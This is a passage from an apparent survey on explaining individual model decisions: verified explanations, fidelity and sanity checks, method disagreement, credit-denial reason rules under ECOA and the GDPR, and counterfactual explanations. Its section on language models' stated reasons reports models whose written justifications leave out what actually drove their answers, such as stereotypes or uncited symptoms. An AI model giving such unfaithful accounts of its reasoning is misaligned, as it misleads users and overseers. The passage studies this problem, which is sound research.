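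For ordinary networks, the only way to learn how long it takes to find these conditions is to run the search. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) measured how this time grows in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. They used a verifier, a solver built for neural networks, and guaranteed each decision only against limited changes in the pixels that were free to vary. This guarantee is weaker than a full sufficient reason, because a larger change in those pixels could still alter the class.

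For networks with 20 or 100 hidden units, the method took between 14 and 48 seconds per image on average. For a network with about 230,000 hidden units, it took more than seven hours per image on photographs of objects such as aeroplanes and cats, even though no pixel could change by more than about 6 percent of the brightness scale. The reasons included 731 of the 1,024 pixels. The verifier ran out of time on every one of those 731, so it did not show that any of them was necessary.

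De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a looser kind of explanation that separates the pixels for which the verifier found a change of class from those on which it reached no conclusion. The program leaves the undecided pixels free while it tests the others, which makes a change of class easier to find. On average over only three images, this took under two hours per image and found such changes for 467 pixels. The average total number of pixels kept was almost the same, but the viewer learns for which of them the verifier found a change of class.

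Another way to save time is to calculate approximate bounds. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most that each pixel could help a competing class. It adds these amounts up for a group of pixels and frees the group if the total can't overturn the decision. MACIE similarly compared its known total with the most that unknown inputs could change it. Freeing every pixel that passes the test on its own would be unsafe, because two pixels may be able to replace each other, as savings and a repayment record can at the bank.

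On a network that recognises traffic signs, this took 7.4 seconds per image and kept 322 pixels on average. An earlier exact method took 185 seconds and kept 338 pixels. The guarantee is just as strong, but some of the remaining pixels may be unnecessary because the bounds are approximate. Boumazouza and colleagues also obtained guaranteed reasons for a deeper image network, which they consider out of reach for exact methods alone.

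These networks are still small compared with those in common use. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (November 2026) acknowledges that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks. A program can still search for an anchor on those networks, because the search only requires running the model.

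## Checking the explanation of one decision

If a solver has proved that certain facts guarantee a decision, the explanation needs no further check, because the solver has already ruled out counterexamples. Anchors, surrogates and attributions come without such a proof, so they can look sensible and still misdescribe the model. For most models, there are no known correct scores to compare them with, but people can run the model again and see whether it behaves as the explanation implies.

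### Agreement with the model near the input

An anchor implies that nearly everyone it covers gets the same decision. A LIME surrogate or a slope implies that the output changes roughly in a straight line close to the input. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, treat such an explanation as a region R around the input, together with a simple classifier g that should imitate the model f inside it. They measure failure by

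local loss = the probability that g(z) ≠ f(z), for a random input z in R.

To estimate the local loss, a program draws inputs from the region, runs both classifiers and counts how often they disagree. For an anchor, the local loss is 100 percent minus the precision, so the bank's rule "approve if steady income and long repayment record", with a precision of 75 percent, has a local loss of 25 percent. An explanation fails if its loss exceeds a preset limit. To judge many explanations at once, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg count how many exceed the limit, because an average loss could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

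Shapley values can't be checked this way, because they come with neither a region nor a simple classifier.

### Altering the features that the explanation names

If an explanation is right about which features mattered, removing them should change the output more than removing others. A program can remove features in order of the scores the explanation gives them and record how fast the output falls. The explanation fails if the output falls no faster than it does with a random order.

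Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a stricter version by Yeh and colleagues, called infidelity, which also tests the sizes of the scores. The scores of the removed features add up to a predicted drop in the output, and

infidelity = the average of (predicted drop − actual drop)².

The table applies this to the approved applicant with an income, a repayment record, savings and no missed payment. Removing a fact means setting it to false, and approval counts as 1. The last three columns show the drops predicted by three sets of scores from the earlier comparison.

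| Facts removed | Actual drop | Leaving out one fact | Shapley values | Linear surrogate, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Repayment record | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Savings | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Income, repayment record | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Income, savings | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Repayment record, savings | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
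| Infidelity | | 0.143 | 0.095 | 0.071 |

The surrogate does best here. But the order reverses if the program removes only one fact at a time: the infidelities are then 0 for leaving out one fact, 0.056 for the Shapley values and 0.063 for the surrogate. Yeh and colleagues showed that every way of choosing the removals has its own best set of scores. A surrogate fitted to all the combinations naturally does best when tested on all of them. Anyone comparing methods with this check should therefore first decide which changes the user cares about. Sarpong and Commey report that a method ranked highest by one published measure often comes last by another.

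Removing features can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall only because the model handles strange inputs badly. Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top features from all the data, training a new model and checking whether its accuracy falls more than after random removals. This takes a lot of computing, and it tests a different model from the one that made the decision. If the bank's applicants had phone contracts exactly when they had incomes, a model retrained without income could use the phone contract and lose no accuracy, even though the original unit depends on income.

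### Repeating the explanation and varying the input

LIME and sampled Shapley values depend on random copies of the input, so a second run can give different scores. Running the method twice and comparing the top features and their signs checks for this. If they differ, that is reason to reject the explanation and use more copies. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of copies until the scores hardly changed, which took 3,000 copies for LIME on tables and 500 on news articles. Slopes always pass this check because they involve no random step. Passing doesn't support an explanation, though, since a program that attributed every refusal to a lack of savings would also pass.

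Similar inputs should usually get similar explanations. Yeh and colleagues measure the largest change in the scores when the input moves by at most a chosen distance r. A program can estimate this by explaining many slightly altered copies of the input. A large change is a failure only if the model treats the two inputs alike. If the approved applicant had no savings, the repayment record's leave-one-out score would correctly rise from 0 to 1, because the approval would then depend on that record.

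More seriously, slopes often fail because many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at edges. Crossing an edge barely changes the output, but the slope can jump. Averaging the slopes over nearby inputs reduces the jumps, and Yeh and colleagues found that under certain conditions this doesn't increase infidelity.

### Randomising the weights

People often judge a heat map of an image by whether it highlights something sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing instead whether an explanation changes when the model's weights change. It should, because the weights hold what the model learned. For example, the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has slopes w₁ and w₂, so new weights give new slopes.

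The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compares the heat maps from before and after. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation between the maps fell to nearly zero once the last layer was random, which counts as a pass. A method fails if its maps stay much the same. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation, which modifies slopes as it calculates them, and the related method Guided Grad-CAM both failed. A companion test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

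The result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks where each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those it produced for a random network. A method that fails on one data set may therefore still be useful on another.

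Passing the weight-randomisation check shows even less, because a program that printed random scores would pass. Such a program would fail the repeated-run check, so the checks are more useful together. Randomising the weights also tests a method in general, so a patient or applicant learns little from it about their own explanation.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work, and 22 of them almost always applied several explanation methods to the same decision. Twenty-one had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all accepted that scores aren't comparable between methods, but they expected the methods to put the same features at the top, in the same order and with the same signs.

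Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. Four compare the top k features of two explanations. They measure the share of features the explanations have in common, and the shares that also have the same rank, the same sign, or both. Suppose one method lists income, savings and missed payments, in that order, and another lists income, missed payments and the repayment record. Two of the three features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only income has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. The other two measures compare how the explanations order any set of features the user selects. One uses rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

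They then compared six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients) on eight models and four data sets. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

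For images, agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two slope methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found no pair of methods that disagreed strongly on every task and measure, so people can't prevent disagreement just by avoiding one pair.

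Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67 percent of the time and a method that multiplies slopes by feature values 7 percent of the time. Their main reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer (33 percent), that its explanation matched their intuition (32 percent), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 percent).

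Fourteen participants had run into such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two measured fidelity or something similar. The article reports that 86 percent relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, but that is 12 of these 14 people, so the percentage is a rough guide at best.

Intuition is a particularly bad way to choose between explanations, because an explanation that reveals a fault in the model will often look wrong. Anyone who prefers the more plausible explanation will then miss the fault. One participant noticed that an explanation gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

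### Whether the disagreement matters

Sarpong and Commey reply that methods which compute different quantities should give different results. The bank's approval illustrates this, since its six sets of scores were all arithmetically correct. Before calling a difference a disagreement, they recommend four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare how they remove features and which baselines they use.
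3. Estimate each method's sampling error by running it with more samples.
4. Report a disagreement only if the first three steps don't account for the difference.

This is good advice for researchers, and it shows that two conflicting explanations can both be right. It doesn't help someone who has two lists and doesn't know what either one measures. Krishna and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had seen one method count a bankruptcy towards a loan refusal and another count it against the refusal. An applicant can't act on both explanations. The advice helps the applicant only if the bank chose a question before choosing a method and tells the applicant what the question was.

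Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods give similar explanations of its decisions, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). But similar explanations can all fail to answer the user's question.

### What attributions can't reveal

Many people try to use attributions to predict how a model's output would change if one feature changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies this use and presents a theorem about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated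 gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

Suppose a model uses only annual income and gives an applicant a 0.6 probability of approval, compared with 0.5 on average. Completeness then fixes the score for income at 0.1, the difference between the two. Slightly more income would raise the applicant's probability to 0.62 in one such model and lower it to 0.58 in another. Both models can have the same average if they also differ for people whose incomes are far from the applicant's. The applicant sees a score of 0.1 in either case and can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

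The theorem extends this to any number of features. Suppose a user relies only on the scores to decide whether a model's output would rise or fall. In the worst case, the user's success rate for models whose output rises and their success rate for models whose output falls add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

The theorem relies on two assumptions. First, the feature must have a range of possible values around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks usually are, but linear models are not, and their scores can correctly show the effect of a change. The theorem also doesn't apply to the bank's unit, because its inputs are only true or false.

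A worst case might be rare among real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. They moved features by up to 10 percent of their range and tested whether the scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method was clearly better than guessing.

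Their remedy is to run the model on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5 percent change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1 percent, and that the test would detect over 90 percent of real effects. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. For a credit model, 20,000 runs take little time.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the decision alone did not rule out. By this definition, slopes are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that the tree has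 a limited depth. An anchor that is always right is informative even for trees of any depth, because it gives the model's decision for a whole region.

This standard is too strict for some purposes. By Günther and colleagues' definition, an anchor with 99 percent precision gives the user no information about a tree of unlimited depth, because any case could be among the exceptions. But someone who meets the anchor's conditions still has good reason to expect the same decision. Günther and colleagues leave such probable conclusions to future work. Their result is more worrying for legal uses, where a person may need to rely on the explanation for a particular case.

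### Why the size of the region matters

People outside the bank can't run its model as often as they like. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider applicants who pool their letters, each containing a decision and an explanation. To check one person's explanation, they need other applicants in the region it covers, so that they can compare the decisions it implies with the decisions those people got.

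About 100 of 800 letters will be relevant to a rule that covers one applicant in eight, but if the rule covers one in a million, a million letters will contain about one other relevant case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of letters needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of people covered by the smallest region. With too few letters, any method of checking will misjudge some combination of model and explanations at least a third of the time. When the regions are reasonably large, about that order of letters is enough.

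The proof assumes that at least one feature, such as body weight, is continuous, and that the outsiders want a fairly precise estimate of how many explanations fail. They see randomly drawn cases and can't choose the inputs.

Making the regions larger isn't always possible. A region containing only the applicant gives a local loss of zero, but the explanation then adds nothing to the decision. If the region contained everybody, the simple classifier would have to replace the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show how bad the compromise can be, using data on three concentric spheres where the middle sphere belongs to one class and the other two to the opposite class. For a point on the outer sphere, any straight-line explanation within a ball is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 13 features,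 as in the heart data, that is about one case in 531,000.

Explanations can be much easier to check when the data are tables of meaningful features. Rudin and Shaposhnik's credit rules each covered about a tenth of the past cases on average, so an outsider with similar records could check many of the rules. For images, each explanation probably applies to such a small region that no realistic collection of explained decisions would be enough to check it.

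The limit doesn't apply to someone who can run the model freely, because they can generate as many inputs inside a region as they need. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore conclude that independent auditors need more access to the model. The access matters most when the organisation giving the explanations has a reason to mislead.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building models whose reasons they already know. According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), many earlier tests of this kind on tabular data are unsuitable for single decisions because they use one correct ranking of features for the whole data set. In the bank's unit, savings can decide one application and make no difference to another, so one ranking can't be right for both.

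For text, Sarpong and Commey recommend a test by Bastings and colleagues. Researchers insert a word that reveals the class, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. To test language models that explain other classifiers, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) instead removes the most important feature from each classifier, such as glucose from one that predicts diabetes. A language model has learned that glucose matters in diabetes, but any explanation that says this classifier used it is wrong.

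No attribution method was best under all the conditions tested in *AGOP-IxG* (2026), so a bank should test methods on a model and data like its own instead of choosing the best-known one.

### Whether a language model's stated reasons are true

A language model can classify a message or a patient and then write out its reasons. To test those reasons, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds a detail to the input, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. Suppose a moderator adds the sender's nationality to a message and the verdict changes from "acceptable" to "abusive". If the written reasons don't mention nationality, they leave out what changed the verdict. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave answers driven by stereotypes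 and justified them without mentioning the stereotype.

Researchers can also ask the model to edit the input so that its decision would change, then run the model on the edited version to check whether the decision changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this test to ten models and also measures how small the edits are. Size matters because a model could pass by rewriting the whole message, which would reveal nothing about the original decision.

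*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a weaker check. The model answers a question with its explanation attached, then answers again after the explanation is rewritten to support a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the explanation counts as faithful. But this shows only that the model follows the explanation it is given, and the original answer may have had another cause.

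Removing the cited reasons is a more direct check. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a test of clinical answers, only 19.2 percent of the symptoms that models cited affected the answer. Anatomy had the highest share of any type of medical concept, at 31.8 percent. In one case, a model cited a heart abnormality and the mother's substance use, but only the heart abnormality affected its answer. These figures are far too low for a doctor to assume that a cited symptom mattered, though they don't prove that all the other reasons were irrelevant, because removing one finding may change nothing if another can take its place.

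*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. One model tried to predict how another would answer altered versions of a question, with and without seeing the other model's explanation. The explanations improved the predictions on average.

Both results can be true, because an explanation can help people predict a model's answers in general even if some of the reasons it lists had no effect on the decision being explained. A doctor who wants to know whether a particular symptom mattered for one patient still has to remove it from the description and run the model again.

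## Giving reasons to the person affected

Someone refused credit, a job or a benefit usually can't rerun the model to find out what mattered, so they depend on the reasons the organisation gives. Some laws specify what those reasons must contain. This is the case in which people most often consider a single-decision explanation enough, because the applicant mainly wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake and what to do about it.

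### The American duty to state specific reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give written reasons when they refuse an application, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit. They can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low.

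The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, summarised further detail from the regulation's official interpretations in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered, and it can't leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

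Under a separate law, a lender that used a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because what lowered the score may not be why the lender refused credit.

ECOA covers only credit. No general federal law requires employers to tell applicants why they were rejected. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the government must tell people on welfare its reasons before it stops their payments.

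### Turning a score into reasons

Lenders usually state their reasons in short standard phrases called reason codes, such as "length of credit history". They choose the codes by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with a reference value.

| Factor | Applicant | Highest possible | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 25 | 50 | 42 | 33 |
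| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 40 | 32 | 31 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| Recent applications for credit | 20 | 25 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 160 | 112 | 102 |

The official interpretations describe two acceptable methods. One picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, which puts late payments first (17 points below) and card use second (12). The other uses the average of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, which puts card use first (11 points below) and late payments second (8).

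Lenders may use other methods if the results are substantially similar. Comparing the applicant's points with the maximum for each factor would probably not qualify here, because it ranks length of credit history first, with a shortfall of 30 points. Most applicants lose many points on that factor, so it does little to explain why this one failed. A lender using this method and giving only two reasons would also leave out card use.

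The comparison with people who just passed seems the most useful to the applicant, but neither accepted method shows how much improvement would be enough. The applicant needs 20 more points. The best possible card use would add exactly 20, and a perfect payment record would add 25, but a letter that lists only "late payments" and "share of card limits in use" includes neither figure.

If a model doesn't add up points, a lender can choose reasons by ranking attributions. The first accepted method is a special case of this, because the differences from the average in an additive score are the Shapley values. With a more complicated model, the choice of attribution method can change the ranking and therefore the reasons in the letter.

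### What became of the guidance on complex models

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that the duty applies in full to lenders whose models are too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding one's own model is no defence. It also warned that methods that explain a model afterwards only approximate it. A lender must therefore be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. This condition is demanding because such methods often disagree with one another.

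The sample refusal form in Regulation B lists 23 reasons and leaves space for one more (National Law Review, *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on this list if none of its reasons was specific and accurate. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

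Lawyers objected in *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023) that the form uses broad phrases, such as "unable to verify income", and that the CFPB was now asking for far more detail. A lender could reasonably have taken the government's form as a guide to the level of detail required, but under the official interpretations, ticking the closest reason on the form was already not enough.

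Neither circular is still in effect, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said that it would issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced the burden on businesses, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It gave these reasons for the whole list and did not identify a mistake in either circular. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but a year later the National Consumer Law Center's library still listed the 2022 circular as withdrawn.

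In the trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) reports that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on complex models in May 2026. The description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so the number may be a mistake.

The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars. The CFPB's amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, but the duty isn't among the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender in December 2026 therefore still has to give specific and accurate reasons, whatever model it uses, although the CFPB is less likely to take action if it doesn't. Applicants can sue under ECOA themselves, and the National Consumer Law Center (2025) has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in such cases.

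### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people special rights when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) also lets them give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

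The main ruling on what the information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman (CK in the judgment) a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. Neither explained the refusal, and the score appeared to contradict it.

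An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had to tell CK more or properly justify not doing so. The agency sent nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK took the city to court. The judges appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose: the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

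The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must enable her to see which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. The agency therefore doesn't have to disclose its full algorithm, but it can't refuse to explain the result because the model is complex.

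The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This would be a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to an input that would have changed the decision. The Court did not say that such an explanation is always enough, and by itself it may not be. If a bank tells an applicant only that having savings would have reversed a refusal, the applicant still doesn't know that the bank also used their income and payment record. The bank could tell them this by also listing the data it used.

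If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country can't decide this in advance, because each case has to be weighed separately.

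### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right is weaker when a person makes the final decision, because it mainly concerns decisions that a computer makes alone. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases because it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many of those used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. The person affected can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

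Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses just mentioned. Those rules are in a different chapter from Article 86, so postponing them wouldn't by itself delay the right to an explanation. But it could weaken the right, because the chapter containing those rules also defines which systems are high-risk, and a lender could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until that definition applies. For a fully automated refusal, an applicant has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

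### Finding the smallest change that would have altered the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. They wanted an explanation to help a person understand the decision, contest it, and see what would lead to a better result in future. In one of their examples, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. The applicant learns this without seeing the model, so the bank can keep most of it secret.

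To find a counterfactual, a program looks for an input x′ that gets the desired output y′ and is as close as possible to the person's real input x. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is the distance from the real input. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The distance adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature typically varies between people:

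d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

Without this division, the result would depend on whether the program measured income in pounds or in thousands of pounds.

Suppose a lender's score is 0.2 + 0.01 × income − 0.02 × debts, with both amounts in thousands of euros, and the lender approves scores of at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10 scores 0.3. Either raising the income to 50 or paying off all the debts would bring the score to 0.5. If the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debts, the first change has a distance of 20/10 = 2 and the second has a distance of 10/4 = 2.5, so the program returns the first.

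| λ | Income in x′ | Debts in x′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 10 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 45 | 10 | 0.450 |
| 1,000 | 49.5 | 10 | 0.495 |
| 10,000 | 49.95 | 10 | 0.4995 |

At λ = 25, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the program changes nothing. As λ grows, the income approaches 50. The debts stay the same because raising income by one MAD adds 0.1 to the score, while cutting debt by one MAD adds only 0.08. This way of measuring distance tends to produce explanations that change few features, which makes them easier to read.

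For a neural network, the program improves x′ step by step by following the slope of the whole expression. Different starting points may lead to different answers, and each can be a valid counterfactual.

### Which change to tell the applicant

The most obvious difficulty is that any of several changes would often reverse the decision. The five-input bank refused the applicant who had an income and a repayment record but no savings and a recent missed payment. Changing either of the last two facts would have led to approval. Each is a single change, so the two may be equally distant from the original application, but the applicant can act on them in different ways. They can work towards having savings, and they can dispute the missed payment if they paid on time.

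A bank that reports only one change could also pick the one least likely to cause it trouble. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals. This solves most of the problem when the list is short, as it is for this applicant, where two sentences cover both single changes. With hundreds of features, somebody still has to choose which changes to report, and the choice should depend on whether the person wants to reapply or contest the refusal.

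Nobody can become younger or undo a late payment, so the program can leave such features fixed when it looks for changes to recommend. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) describes a program for linear models that searches only for changes a person could make and can prove when there are none. But a change nobody can make may be the strongest reason to contest a decision, so an applicant needs to know if a different recorded race would have reversed a refusal.

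Even when an applicant can change one feature, doing so may change others, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). For example, an applicant might raise their income by changing jobs, but lose points for having been with their employer only a short time. The lender can account for this only if it knows how the features affect each other in people's lives, which the model doesn't show.

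The model may also change before the person reapplies. Suppose the applicant spends a year building up savings while the bank makes its unit stricter by changing the constant from −9 to −11. The missed payment still counts, so the new score is −1 and the bank refuses again. The explanation was correct when the bank gave it, but the applicant had reasonably treated it as advice about the future.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could agree to honour a counterfactual if the person meets its conditions within a set period. This protects the applicant best, but it would make the bank accept people whom its newer model classifies as too risky. A less binding precaution is to recommend a change that exceeds the threshold by a margin. With savings and no recent missed payment, the applicant would score 5 under the old unit and 3 under the new one. However, the bank would then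 be asking for more than its current model requires. At the least, the bank should give the date of the decision and say that its criteria may change.

### Contesting a decision without knowing how others were treated

A person can contest some decisions using only information about their own case. For example, the bank may have based its refusal on a clerical error, used information it had no right to use, or overlooked an important circumstance. The Court of Justice connected the right to an explanation with this kind of challenge, because people can't contest a decision effectively unless they understand the reasons for it.

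A single-decision explanation can also expose direct discrimination, as it did for the defendants whose predictions depended on their recorded race. But the person has to trust the bank to run its model on the altered application and report the result honestly.

That trust is the main argument for looking at other people's results. The expert in Vienna wanted a year of scores because CK could not tell from her own whether the agency had used the rule it described. CK had good reason to doubt it, since the score the agency sent her didn't fit the refusal. With the other scores, she could have looked for people with similar data and very different results. A rule consistent with all the lender's past cases, as in Rudin and Shaposhnik's method, would be useful, but an applicant can't check that consistency without seeing the cases.

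Some kinds of unfairness appear only when people compare groups. Suppose that 100 people from each of two districts apply to the bank, all with an income, a repayment record and a recent missed payment, so that each decision depends on whether the applicant has savings. If 60 people in one district have savings and only 20 in the other, the bank approves 60 and 20. The bank could truthfully tell everyone it refuses that savings would have changed the result, but none of them could tell from their own letter that one district did much worse than the other. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for bias.

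Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment to Regulation B removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. An unequal result now counts for less under that regulation. Deliberate discrimination in lending is still illegal, and comparisons with other applicants can help to prove it in court.

The usual objection to showing applicants other people's results is that credit records are private. The Court of Justice's procedure partly answers this objection, because an authority or court can examine the records and decide how much the applicant may see. That body could also check the explanation more thoroughly than the applicant could, by running the model on altered inputs.

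But someone has to bring the case first. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's judgment. The court then sent the dispute, which was over a €10-a-month phone contract, back to Vienna. Few people who are refused credit will pursue a case for that long. Regular inspections by an authority with access to the model and the records would protect many more of them, including those who never suspect anything is wrong.

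## Learning about the whole model from many single decisions

An inspector with access to the bank's model could explain every decision on record, but nobody has time to read thousands of explanations. A few that look sensible are weak evidence about the model's other decisions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that heat maps of individual predictions can't establish that a model consistently avoids relying on the wrong features. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to select, group, add up or merge explanations of single decisions.

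### Choosing which decisions to read

Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a person will read at most B explanations. Their program, SP-LIME, chooses them like this:

1. Run LIME on every case in a data set. Call the score of feature j in case i Wᵢⱼ.
2. Give each feature an overall importance, Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|).
3. Pick the case whose explanation contains the features with the greatest total importance.
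4. Pick the case that adds the most importance from features not yet shown, and repeat until there are B cases.

A case adds nothing if all its features have already appeared, so the program picks other cases first. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, but this procedure always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best coverage.

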